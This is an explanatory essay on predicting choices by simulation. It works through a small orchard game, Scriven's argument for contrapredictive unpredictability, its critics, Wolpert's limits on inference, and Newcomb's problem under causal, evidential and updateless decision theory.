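# Predicting human decisions by simulation: omniscient and bounded predictors

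## What it means to predict a decision, and to win by it

Game theorists and philosophers have long studied situations in which one agent predicts another's choice and can act on the prediction. The extreme case is simulation, in which one player runs a working copy of the other's mind to see what it will choose. If a player can do this, has it won?

The question doesn't specify how much the copy reveals or what would count as winning. The answer depends on both, and much of the disagreement about prediction comes from people making different assumptions about them without saying so. Below, the chooser is the agent, usually a human, whose decision someone else forecasts. The predictor is the agent that makes the forecast and may act on it.

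### Four kinds of predictor

An omniscient predictor always correctly predicts the chooser's choice, including the result of any coin the chooser tosses, and uses no resources to do so. This is a stipulation, with no explanation of how the predictor does it.

A perfect simulator runs an exact copy of the chooser's decision process on the same inputs and reads off the result, so it is right whenever the process is deterministic and the predictor knows the inputs. Either condition can fail. For example, the predictor may not know about a remark the chooser hears a minute before she decides. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss computer programs rather than people, and they list further ways the method can fail. The other side may share fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and the simulated agent may be able to tell the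 simulation from reality.

A bounded predictor has limited data, computing power or time. These limits usually cause errors, so the forecast matches the choice only with some probability p, the predictor's accuracy. A person guessing what a friend will order in a restaurant is a bounded predictor.

A predictor can also be limited by having to pay for each forecast. This fee can vary independently of the predictor's reliability. Kovařík and colleagues study a simulator that is perfectly reliable, even predicting the outcome of the other player's randomising, but requires a fee to use. They contrast it with Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's work on "translucent" players, which in their terms amounts to simulation that is free and unreliable. With a fee, the predictor must decide whether to pay for a forecast, and the chooser can try to guess that decision.

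An argument that starts with a perfect simulator can easily end up assuming an omniscient predictor. This does no harm when the chooser is a deterministic machine in a known situation, but it matters a lot when the chooser can decide by flipping a coin.

### The action and the odds behind it

A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. A predictor might learn only the probabilities, or it might learn which action will be drawn. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate the difference with an example in which Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can examine it beforehand. Suppose the robot uses an internal random number generator to choose each move with probability one third. Learning these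 probabilities doesn't help Alice, but she wins every time if she can learn the move itself.

If Bob instead does the randomising himself, by drawing one of three robots that can each make only one move, Alice's weaker examination becomes as good as the stronger one. The draw has already happened by the time she looks, so the robot she examines plays, say, rock with probability one. The overall odds are the same as before.

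The same goes for people. Suppose someone makes a decision by tossing a coin. A perfect simulator can predict the decision if they tossed the coin before it copied them and they remember the result. If they toss it afterwards, the simulator can predict only the odds, and only an omniscient predictor could predict the decision itself.

### A small game

The standard vocabulary of game theory is easiest to learn from an example. This one is invented, and the author calculated all figures drawn from it. Nora owns an orchard, and each night she either guards it or sleeps. Sam either works an evening shift or raids the orchard. Nora clears 10 pounds on a quiet night, guarding costs her 2, and a scuffle with a raider costs 2 more. Sam earns 12 from his shift, 15 from stolen pears, and nothing if Nora catches him. Neither knows the other's choice when making their own. A payoff table shows these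 outcomes, with Nora's payoff first in each cell.

| | Sam works | Sam raids |
|---|---|---|
| Nora guards | 8, 12 | 6, 0 |
| Nora sleeps | 10, 12 | 0, 15 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Nora sleeps, Sam's best response is to raid, which gets him 15 rather than 12. If Sam raids, Nora's best response is to guard. If she guards, he should work, and if he works, she should sleep, so the cycle repeats.

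A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that each is a best response to the other. As the circle shows, no pair of fixed actions qualifies here. But John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomize among their actions. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, explain how to find it in a table like this one: each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between their actions. If Nora guards with probability g, raiding gives Sam 15(1 − g) on average, which equals the 12 he gets by not raiding when g is one fifth. If Sam raids with probability r, Nora gets an average of 8 − 2r by guarding and 10 − 10r by sleeping, which are equal when r is one quarter. So in equilibrium Nora guards one night in five and Sam raids one night in four, with average payoffs of 7.50 for her and 12 for him.

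Nora's probabilities depend only on Sam's payoffs, not her own. Turocy and von Stengel call this the least intuitive aspect of a mixed equilibrium. If guarding became more expensive for her, then in equilibrium she would guard as often as before and Sam would raid more often.

A player's guaranteed payoff is the most that player can secure on average whatever the other does. Game theorists also call it the maximin value, because it is the largest of the worst cases:

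$$\max_{\sigma}\ \min_{a}\ u(\sigma, a)$$

where σ ranges over the player's own strategies, mixed ones included, a over the other player's actions, and u is the player's average payoff. Nora's guaranteed payoff is 6. She gets at least that by guarding every night, and any chance of sleeping lowers what she can count on against a raid. Sam's is 12, from his shift.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability can expect to break even against any opponent who can't foresee the move. Against an omniscient predictor, the player no longer has this guarantee. Nora's guaranteed 6 depends on a fixed action, so it holds against every kind of predictor. Even if Sam knows for certain that she will be standing there with a torch, that doesn't help him get at the pears.

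Commitment means fixing one's action, or a rule for choosing it, so that the other player must respond to it. Suppose Nora could bind herself to guard every night and let Sam know. He would work, and she would get 8, more than her 7.50 in equilibrium. She does better still by binding herself to a probability. If Sam knows only that she guards one night in four, a raid is worth 11.25 to him, so he stays at his shift and Nora averages 9.50. Turocy and von Stengel warn that, in a game with conflicting interests, a player who has to announce a fixed action can do worse than if both players moved simultaneously, so the familiar advantage of moving first should be understood as the advantage of committing to a randomised choice.

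A chooser who knows that the predictor will foresee her action and respond to it is in much the same position as one who has committed to the action, because she can take the response into account when she chooses.

### Copying, counting and reasoning from incentives

Simulation is only one way for Sam to predict what Nora will do. He could keep a record of the nights she guarded and extrapolate. He could also ask what she wants and work out what a sensible person in her place would do. If Nora were a program, he could inspect her code and reason about it without running it. Kovařík and colleagues mention this option alongside making a copy.

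Statistical prediction requires data, but not an understanding of why people choose as they do. If Nora tends to sleep after market days, a long enough record will show it even if nobody, including Nora, can explain it. If her choices have no such pattern, a hundred nights of records will show that she guarded on twenty, give or take four, but won't make tonight's choice any easier to predict.

Predicting a choice from incentives requires no records of the chooser, but it does require her payoffs, her beliefs and the assumption that she acts sensibly on both. Much of game theory is forecasting of this sort. Turocy and von Stengel write that the branches that assume rational players aim to predict how such players will play, or to advise someone who has to face them. An encyclopedia entry also called *Game Theory* explains that in a Nash equilibrium each player's action is optimal given his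 or her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. So if play departs from equilibrium, somebody has either chosen badly or misread the situation. People do both, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats whether the theory can predict human behaviour well, even in principle, as an open philosophical question. In the orchard, even if Nora is perfectly rational, Sam can deduce only that she guards one night in five, not whether she is guarding tonight.

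He could learn that from a faithful copy of her, so long as she isn't going to toss a coin later. This is the main attraction of simulation over the alternatives. Evidence about one method doesn't automatically transfer to another, because a program can forecast people well from their records without containing anything like a copy of them, and an agent could have a perfect copy without any theory of why the copy behaves as it does.

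### Three senses of defeat

"The predictor defeats the chooser" can mean that the predictor ends up with more than the chooser, that the predictor ends up with more than it would have had without the forecast, or that the chooser ends up with less than she would have had if nobody had forecast her decision. The orchard example shows that these outcomes don't always occur together. The table compares average payoffs in equilibrium, where nobody has a forecast, with those in four situations where one player does (again the author's own arithmetic).

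| Situation | Predictor's payoff, without and with the forecast | Chooser's payoff, without and with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sam foresees Nora's action; she has no idea | 12, then 14.40 | 7.50, then 1.60 |
| Sam foresees Nora's action; she knows he does | 12, then 12 | 7.50, then 8 |
| Sam learns only Nora's probabilities; she knows he does | 12, then 12 | 7.50, then 9.50 |
| Nora foresees Sam's action; he knows she does | 7.50, then 10 | 12, then 12 |

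When Nora is unaware of the forecast, she keeps guarding one night in five, Sam raids on the other four, and she loses in every sense. Once she knows, she guards every night. Sam still ends up with more than she does, but his foresight gains him nothing and leaves her slightly better off. She does better still if he can see only her odds of guarding. If Nora is the predictor instead, Sam stops raiding, because she would be waiting for him, and she can sleep through the night. Her foresight earns her 2.50 a night and costs him nothing, though he still ends up with more money than she does.

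The case where Nora is unaware also shows how much accuracy is worth. Suppose Sam's forecast is right with probability p whether she guards or sleeps, and he always acts on it. His average is then 9.6 + 4.8p, which exceeds 12 when p is greater than one half, so he gains from a forecast even slightly better than guessing. A perfect forecast is worth 2.40 a night to him, so he should pay no more than that for one.

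But accuracy alone can be misleading. Nora sleeps four nights in five, so a forecaster who predicts "sleep" every night is right 80 per cent of the time. If Sam acts on that forecast, he raids every night and earns 12, the same as his shift pays. The forecast is worth something to him only if it distinguishes the nights she guards from the nights she sleeps.

Each sense of defeat has its own weakness as a test. Comparing the two players' payoffs makes sense only if they share a unit, such as money or points, and generally they don't. Turocy and von Stengel liken payoffs to degrees on a temperature scale, because a player's payoffs can be stretched or shifted without changing the preferences they represent. Even with a common unit, the predictor's lead may come from an advantage it already had, as when Sam was ahead of Nora before he could foresee anything.

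The other two senses avoid both problems, but they need a baseline for what would have happened without the forecast. The orchard has a single equilibrium, which can serve as the baseline. Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, has several equilibria, so whether prediction helped or hurt depends on which one would have occurred without it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty according to its forecast of what the chooser will take. The usual story gives the predictor no payoff, so we can assess only the chooser's loss.

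A loss for the chooser also doesn't have to be a gain for the predictor. Kovařík and colleagues show that making simulation available can benefit either player at the other's expense, and that in some games it leaves both worse off. Simply calling the chooser "defeated" would obscure these differences, so each case from here on is judged by all three tests, and by what the chooser can still guarantee herself.

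## A chooser who does the opposite of what is predicted

Nora doesn't mind if Sam foresees that she will guard the orchard, because she does no worse when he knows. A poker player deciding whether to bluff does mind being predicted, because she loses money if her opponent knows what she will do. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that if a clever enough chooser cares most about escaping prediction, nobody can predict her, even with complete information about her. Philosophers were still replying to him in the 2020s. Much of the dispute is about whether the chooser can learn the forecast, and whether she or the predictor can do more calculation.

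### Scriven's argument

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls a chooser "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose she values two options at 10 and 7, and surprising the predictor adds 5 to either. If the predictor expects her to choose the better option, she prefers the worse one, because it is worth 12 as a surprise and the better one is worth 10.

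Scriven also assumes that she chooses rationally among at least two options, all of them open to her. She knows what information the predictor has about her, and she can work out what follows from it before she has to choose. He then supposes that a correct forecast is possible and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will go left, and that she will in fact go left.
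2. The predictor is rational, so he forecasts left.
3. She has the same information and can make the same inference, so she knows that he forecasts left.
4. She would rather surprise him, so she goes right.
5. This contradicts the first step. So his information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

The chooser can defy a forecast without being told what it is. Social scientists already knew that announcing a prediction can defeat it, as when a published poll changes how people vote, and a predictor can avoid that by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven agreed that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but he thought his case was worse for the predictor, because a true forecast is "unmakable" even in private.

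The chooser also does better by duplicating the forecast than by picking at random. If she picks one of n options at random, each equally likely, a predictor who can't foresee her pick still guesses it one time in n. Duplication prevents these lucky guesses, which gains her 2.50 on average in the example above.

The predictor knows that the chooser will do the opposite of what he predicts, but he can't get around this by reversing his forecast before he writes it down. As Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), she duplicates everything he does, including the reversal. If he first gets left and changes it to right, she follows the same steps, arrives at right, and goes left. Reversing again doesn't help, because she violates whichever forecast he finally settles on.

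If she has two options, a third person who sees that final forecast can predict her choice by naming the other option. With ten, as Scriven observes, he can say only which option she won't take. She may also want to surprise him, and if she knows what he knows, she can try. But with n options she can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts, so if she has two options and one person forecasts left and another right, one of them will be correct whatever she does.

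### The argument as a program

Scriven remarks that the motive is easy to program. In the code below, `predictor` stands for any procedure that takes a program and returns a forecast of what that program will do.

```
def chooser():
    forecast = predictor(chooser)
    if forecast == "left":
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

If the predictor returns "left", the program returns "right", and vice versa, so neither forecast can be correct. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst notes the parallel with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing also supposed that an all-purpose predictor existed, then constructed a program that does the opposite of what it forecasts.

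The code also shows a gap in the argument. Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser by running `chooser`. The copy first calls the predictor, which starts another copy, which calls the predictor again, and no call ever returns, so the predictor makes no forecast and the chooser makes no choice. If she has a deadline, one of them has to stop first, and Scriven's proof doesn't establish which.

### Whether both sides can finish

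Lewis and Richardson based their reply on this gap. The predictor's failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if he is as good as a predictor could be. He must have perfect knowledge, calculate without error, and be able to do enough calculation to finish. The chooser needs all of this too, to be sure of duplicating his forecast. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they found no reason to accept it.

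They illustrate the point with two diagrams. In both, the vertical axis shows how much calculation the predictor can do, and the horizontal axis shows how much the chooser can do. One region marks where the predictor can finish calculating, and another marks where the chooser can. In the first diagram, which shows the premise as true, the regions overlap in the upper right, so both sides finish if both have enough capacity. In the second, the regions never overlap, so at least one side always fails to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the forecast, and the predictor is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess.

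An invented example, with the author's own arithmetic, shows how the regions can fail to meet. The predictor runs a copy of the chooser, and the chooser runs a copy of the predictor. Setting up a copy takes 10 steps, and each step of the copy then takes one step to run. Each side has an allowance, the number of steps it can run the copy before giving up. If the predictor's copy reaches a choice, he forecasts that choice, and if he gives up, he guesses "left". If the chooser's copy reaches a forecast, she does the opposite, and if she gives up, she goes left.

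| Predictor's allowance | Chooser's allowance | What happens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | She gives up at step 1,010 and goes left; he sees his copy do this and forecasts left at step 1,020 | Correct |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | He gives up at step 5,010 and guesses left; she sees her copy do this and goes right at step 5,020 | Wrong |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | She gives up at step 20,010 and goes left; he forecasts left at step 20,020 | Correct |
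| 5,000 | 5,000 | Both give up at step 5,010; he guesses left and she goes left | Correct by luck |

To finish, the predictor and the chooser must each run for 10 steps longer than the other. They can't both do this, so the Compatibility Premise is false in this example.

The steps measure calculation rather than time. In the first row he needs 1,020 steps and she needs 1,010, so at equal speeds he would finish his forecast just after she chose. If his machine is ten times as fast as hers, he finishes when she has completed only 102 of her 1,010 steps.

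The chooser with 20,000 steps defeats a predictor with 5,000 and loses to one with 100,000. With 200,000 steps she would defeat that predictor too, but one with even more steps would defeat her. So for every predictor there is some chooser he can't predict. It doesn't follow that there is some chooser whom no predictor can predict, just as every whole number has a larger one although there is no largest whole number. Lewis and Richardson accept the claim about every predictor but reject the one about a single chooser, which they think Scriven wanted. They suspect that ordinary language hides the difference. "Both can do enough calculation" may mean that each could do enough against a given opponent, which is true, or that both could do enough against each other.

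Scriven may have been closer to them than they allowed. He considers the objection that someone who knew more could still make the forecast. He answers with a comparison to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain systems of mathematics always leave some formula unprovable, however one strengthens them. The theorem doesn't identify one formula that is unprovable in every system. Likewise, he says, each gain in knowledge about a person makes some predictions possible, but new ones will be impossible. This claim covers every predictor, and on this reading it doesn't require a chooser whom none of them can predict.

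Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who can calculate without limit and who puts off her choice until she has either duplicated the forecast or found that the predictor can't finish. Nobody could predict her. But if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and neither would stop until finished. If one finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

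The predictor and the chooser can both easily finish their calculations if the predictor takes a shortcut. For example, he might predict that she will go left because she went left the last five times. She can quickly work out his prediction and go right. This beats a bounded predictor, but it shows only that his method was fallible, not that a better method would fail.

In the example, a chooser with too small an allowance of steps loses every time, because a fixed fallback is as easy to predict as any other fixed action. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between her two options when she runs out of steps, a simulator who can't foresee the toss is right only half the time, even if she has no more computing power than he does.

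### Forecasts that reach the chooser

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that computing speed is beside the point. In their version the chooser has nothing to calculate. At a fixed time the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. Call what he writes P. At a later time the chooser picks 0 or 1, which we can call A. The forecast is correct if P = A. The "revelation condition" is that P reaches the chooser before she acts. If it does, she picks the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would then have to satisfy

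$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution.

Dorst describes a device that meets these conditions. It has a red light and a green light, and when somebody feeds it a forecast of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other. The device thwarts every predictor who has to give it a forecast, however much computing power he has. Lewis and Richardson argued that Scriven was not entitled to this conclusion, but here it follows from the revelation condition. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen to a predictor "forced to reveal its prediction" to such a device. There is no paradox if the predictor can keep its prediction from the device.

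Rummens and Cuypers think the difference between their version and Scriven's isn't significant, because in both the chooser does the opposite of the forecast. But the two choosers need very different amounts of calculation. Theirs reads the forecast on a slip of paper, which takes almost none, whereas Scriven's reproduces it by running a copy of the predictor, which takes about as many steps as the predictor needed. So Lewis and Richardson's objection still works against Scriven's chooser, but not against one who can read the slip.

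Rummens and Cuypers say that a predictor who can keep revising his forecast until the last instant can be right by waiting until the chooser no longer has time to react. They don't think this deserves to be called prediction, so they fix a time for the forecast well before the choice.

The predictor may know what the chooser will do even when he has to reveal his prediction to her. Suppose everyone knows that he writes 0 whenever he can't find a solution. Then she will pick 1, and he can see this as well as anyone. But he can't write 1, because then she would pick 0. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) likewise notes that a predictor can have the correct answer stored in memory and be unable to reveal it without making it false.

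### Predictors inside and outside the world

The slip of paper is part of the same world as the person who reads it. Rummens and Cuypers call a predictor "embedded" if it belongs to the universe it predicts, and "external" if it doesn't. The model for an external predictor is Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows the laws of nature and the position of everything at one moment, and calculates everything else from them. In Rummens and Cuypers' account, this intellect observes from outside, and nothing in the universe can react to its predictions.

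They explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both what the embedded predictor writes, P, and what the chooser does, A. The external predictor's forecast, P\*, is a separate quantity that the predictor can always set equal to A, which gives three equations for three unknowns. The embedded predictor is correct only if P = A. That adds a third equation to the two that already fix P and A, so there may be no solution. For example, P might be 0 and A might be 1. An external predictor can still forecast both the 0 on the slip and the chooser's 1.

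The chooser can't defy an external predictor. Its forecast is by definition whatever she does, so she would have to do the opposite of what she does. She also can't defy the omniscient predictor, which is always right by stipulation, as long as she can't learn its forecasts. If we put it in her world and require it to show her its forecast, the stipulation becomes contradictory. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Rummens himself concedes that the powers of a predictor outside the universe are not well defined, which is probably a good reason to drop the idea of an external predictor altogether.

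Dorst agrees that embedding matters but thinks it explains too little, because we can know that a forecast is a physical event and still wonder why a being with complete knowledge can't exist alongside a cheap device with two lights. His own answer is that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the device will do later, so an embedded predictor can't know them all in advance. His statement of the conflict is more useful than this solution for working out who defeats whom. If a predictor is never wrong, three things can't all be true: it makes a forecast about the device, somebody feeds the forecast to the device, and the device works properly. If any one of them is false, the predictor and the device can coexist.

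Telling someone a forecast can also help the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers describe a "fatalist" chooser who always does what the forecast says she will. The equation becomes P = P, so either 0 or 1 would be a correct forecast, and the predictor can pick the one he prefers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes the more general point that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which of the consistent forecasts to announce.

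Most people probably fall somewhere between always defying a forecast and always going along with it. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people accept some forecasts and reject others, for instance when they discover that the predictor is using his foresight to manipulate them. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control". It is compatible with determinism, since a machine could follow the same rule, but the forecast must reach the person in time.

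### Wolpert's limits of inference

The physicist David Wolpert proved that any predictor embedded in a universe must fail on some question about that universe, even if nobody in it is trying to avoid prediction. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives the original proof, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) restates it more simply.

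Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and let u be one of them. An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. X(u) is how the device is set up in history u, which includes the question it considers. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in some history. Let Γ be any feature of the history that can take at least two values, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ equal γ?" In symbols:

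$$\forall \gamma\ \exists x\ \forall u:\quad X(u)=x \ \Rightarrow\ \big(Y(u)=1 \iff \Gamma(u)=\gamma\big)$$

The theorem is that for every device there is some Γ that it doesn't infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers whether Y equals −1, the value that stands for "no". No such setup exists, because the device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no.

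The same reasoning applies to a question about the future. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question at eleven o'clock. The question is whether the state of the world at noon will fall outside the set of states that are possible if the computer answers yes. If it answers yes, the state will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the state will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Wolpert adds that the computer's answer would still be wrong if somebody typed the correct answer into the program beforehand.

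The proof holds however much computing power the device has, and Wolpert says the result would apply even to a device that could do things no ordinary computer can. It doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert also considers adding a second device to answer the questions the first gets wrong, with an overseer to choose between them. The whole collection then counts as a single device, and there is a question it can't answer either.

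This result limits a device's ability to infer everything much more than its ability to infer any particular thing. Wolpert also proves that for any given Γ there is some device that infers it, and notes that we often don't care whether a device can infer an arbitrary set of functions. A weather forecaster's work doesn't suffer if she can't answer trick questions about her own answers. A question about the chooser's action is of this kind only if the action depends on the predictor's answer in the right way, as it does when the chooser reads the slip and does the opposite.

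Wolpert's second theorem is about two devices that try to predict each other. He proves that they can't each infer the other's answer if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, however powerful their computers are.

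As in Lewis and Richardson's second diagram, two sides can't both succeed against each other, but one of them can. Wolpert's theorem allows one device in a set of mutually distinguishable devices to infer all the others, so a chooser can't use the theorem to show that a particular predictor will fail to predict her.

### A forecast in a sealed envelope

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson isn't much impressed by paradoxes of this kind. He grants that Alice must not tell Bob her forecast before he acts, but she can put it in a sealed envelope for him to open afterwards. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that he can't read until she releases the key and that she can't change in the meantime. Aaronson thinks that if her forecasts were reliably correct, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much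 as if he had known them in advance.

Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob has to simulate him. Aaronson cites a result from complexity theory that a program taking about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The obstacle he takes seriously is that Alice might be physically unable to gather enough information about Bob's brain to simulate it.

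Sealing the forecast in an envelope stops a chooser who has to read it, including the device with two lights. It isn't enough to stop Scriven's chooser, who would work out the forecast herself. To stop her, the predictor needs either more computing power than she has or information that she doesn't know he has. Scriven accepts the second possibility, and his exceptions to his result include the case where the chooser wrongly believes she knows all the predictor's data. If Sam has noticed that Nora sleeps after market days but Nora hasn't, she can reproduce every inference she thinks he could make and still miss the one he uses.

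Keeping the forecast secret removes most of the obstacle to prediction. Any limited predictor could still face a chooser with the same information and more computing power, who would work out his forecast without seeing it and do the opposite. He also still couldn't answer every question about his own answers. But neither limit stops him from predicting a particular person who has less computing power than he does, or who doesn't know what he knows about her.

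The predictor must then profit from the forecast without giving it away. He can prove that he knew by opening an envelope afterwards, but to gain from knowing, he usually has to act before the chooser has finished choosing. Rummens points out that even secret use of a forecast involves dealings with the chooser, and she might discover the forecast through them. Scriven advises a predictor with good hidden data to save it for a very large gain, since using it sacrifices later success. In the orchard, if Sam raids on all 24 nights in a month that Nora sleeps and on none of the six that she guards, she will probably suspect that he can tell, and will start guarding every night.

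## Newcomb's problem with an infallible, a fallible and an outmatched predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows these rules, but she can't see the forecast or what is in the opaque box until she has chosen.

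| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it is. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured one.

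The chooser can guarantee herself at least $1,000 by taking both boxes. Whether the prediction hurts her depends on what she would have faced without it. If a fair coin toss had decided whether the opaque box was filled, taking both boxes would earn her $501,000 on average (this report's calculation, like every sum below without a named source). An accurate predictor leaves a one-boxer much better off than that and a two-boxer much worse off.

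### The causal, evidential and updateless answers

By the time she chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Causal decision theorists conclude that she should take both boxes, because her choice cannot change the contents and taking both gets her an extra $1,000 either way. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell her to take both, whether or not the million was there.

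Evidential decision theorists judge her choice by what it is evidence of. People who take one box nearly always find a million in it, and people who take both nearly always find that box empty. Taking one box is therefore evidence that she will win much more. The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes evidential and causal decision theory as two ways of scoring an option. Both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. The evidential score uses the probability of the outcome given that she takes the option, and the causal score uses the probability that the outcome would follow if she took it.

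Wei Dai proposed a third answer, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In his formulation, the agent and the parts of the world it wants to influence are programs. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the other programs would run if it gave that output, then gives the one with the best expected result. If the predictor runs or models the same program, its forecast also varies with the output, so an updateless agent takes one box.

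Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, instead of choosing an action after the observation. The second is to treat the output of a decision procedure as the same wherever the procedure runs. A causal reasoner who plays against an exact copy of herself still considers the case where she and the copy act differently, although this can't happen, while an updateless agent leaves that case out.

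As Yudkowsky notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, causal theorists agree that a chooser who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her should do so, because her commitment then causes the predictor to fill the box. But this works only if she commits in time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor that bases its forecast on her DNA at birth. No later commitment can affect that forecast, so a causal reasoner would still take both boxes, even if she could bind herself years ahead. Soares and Fallenstein point out the same weakness in a machine that reasons causally and can rewrite itself. It would correct its behaviour for predictions that begin after the rewrite, but would still do badly against anyone who had already copied its original code.

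### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. Write m for the million and k for the thousand. The evidential expected values are

$$V(\text{one box}) = p\,m$$

$$V(\text{both}) = p\,k + (1-p)(m+k) = k + (1-p)\,m$$

One-boxing has the higher value when

$$p\,m > k + (1-p)\,m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2m}$$

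With the usual sums, an evidential reasoner leaves the $1,000 behind if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. For a predictor that is right three times in four, Cooper and colleagues give average payoffs of $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

The derivation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. If 70 per cent of people take one box, a predictor that forecasts "one box" for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. But like the forecaster who said every night that Nora would sleep, it makes the same forecast in every case. It always fills the opaque box, so the chooser's own choice is no evidence of the contents, and she should take both boxes on either theory. An evidential reasoner should compare the probability that the opaque box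 is full if she takes only that box with the probability that it is full if she takes both. She should take one box when the first probability exceeds the second by more than k/m, or one in a thousand.

A causal reasoner doesn't use p to choose between the options. If f is her probability that the box is already full, one-boxing is worth f·m to her and two-boxing is worth f·m + k, so two-boxing is worth k more for every value of f. She may still use p to estimate her winnings. If she knows that she is about to take both boxes and that p is 0.99, she expects to leave with $11,000 on average. She regrets that the predictor foresaw her choice, but she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind because she doesn't think doing so would have put a million in the other box.

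One-boxers point out that they end up with more money. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards a disposition to choose badly, and that a two-boxer never had the chance to get a million. Both descriptions seem accurate. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a way of choosing by what it earns across everyone who has it or by what it earns in the situation the chooser faces.

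Randomising doesn't get around the problem in its usual form. Suppose she uses a coin to take one box with probability q. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson considers a predictor that learns q and fills the box with the same probability. Her average payoff is then 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. An omniscient predictor, which foresees the toss itself, gives her the same average. Nozick stipulated that his predictor leaves the box empty if it expects her to choose at random.

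She can exploit a predictor that learns only the odds and fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely. If she sets q at 0.51, the box is always full and she averages $1,000,490, more than any committed one-boxer can get. The predictor is right about her only 51% of the time.

### Whether certainty changes anything

If the predictor is infallible, two of the four outcomes in the table appear impossible. The chooser can't take only the opaque box and find it empty, or take both boxes and find the opaque one full. That leaves $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the choice looks easy. Nozick defended one-boxing in this case and two-boxing when the predictor is very reliable but fallible.

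An omniscient predictor is right about every choice actually made, so nobody will ever take only the opaque box and find it empty. It doesn't follow that the box's contents would have been different if a player had chosen differently, because the predictor's perfect record doesn't make her choice a cause of what it did earlier. Suppose she takes both boxes and finds $1,000. A causal theorist will say that if she had left the transparent box behind, the opaque one would still have been empty, and the predictor would have made its first mistake.

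Under the stronger assumption that the predictor would have been right whatever the player had done, the contents of the opaque box do depend on her choice. For example, the predictor might always put the million in and drop it through a trapdoor if she reaches for the second box. Causal reasoners take one box in that case, so nobody disagrees about it.

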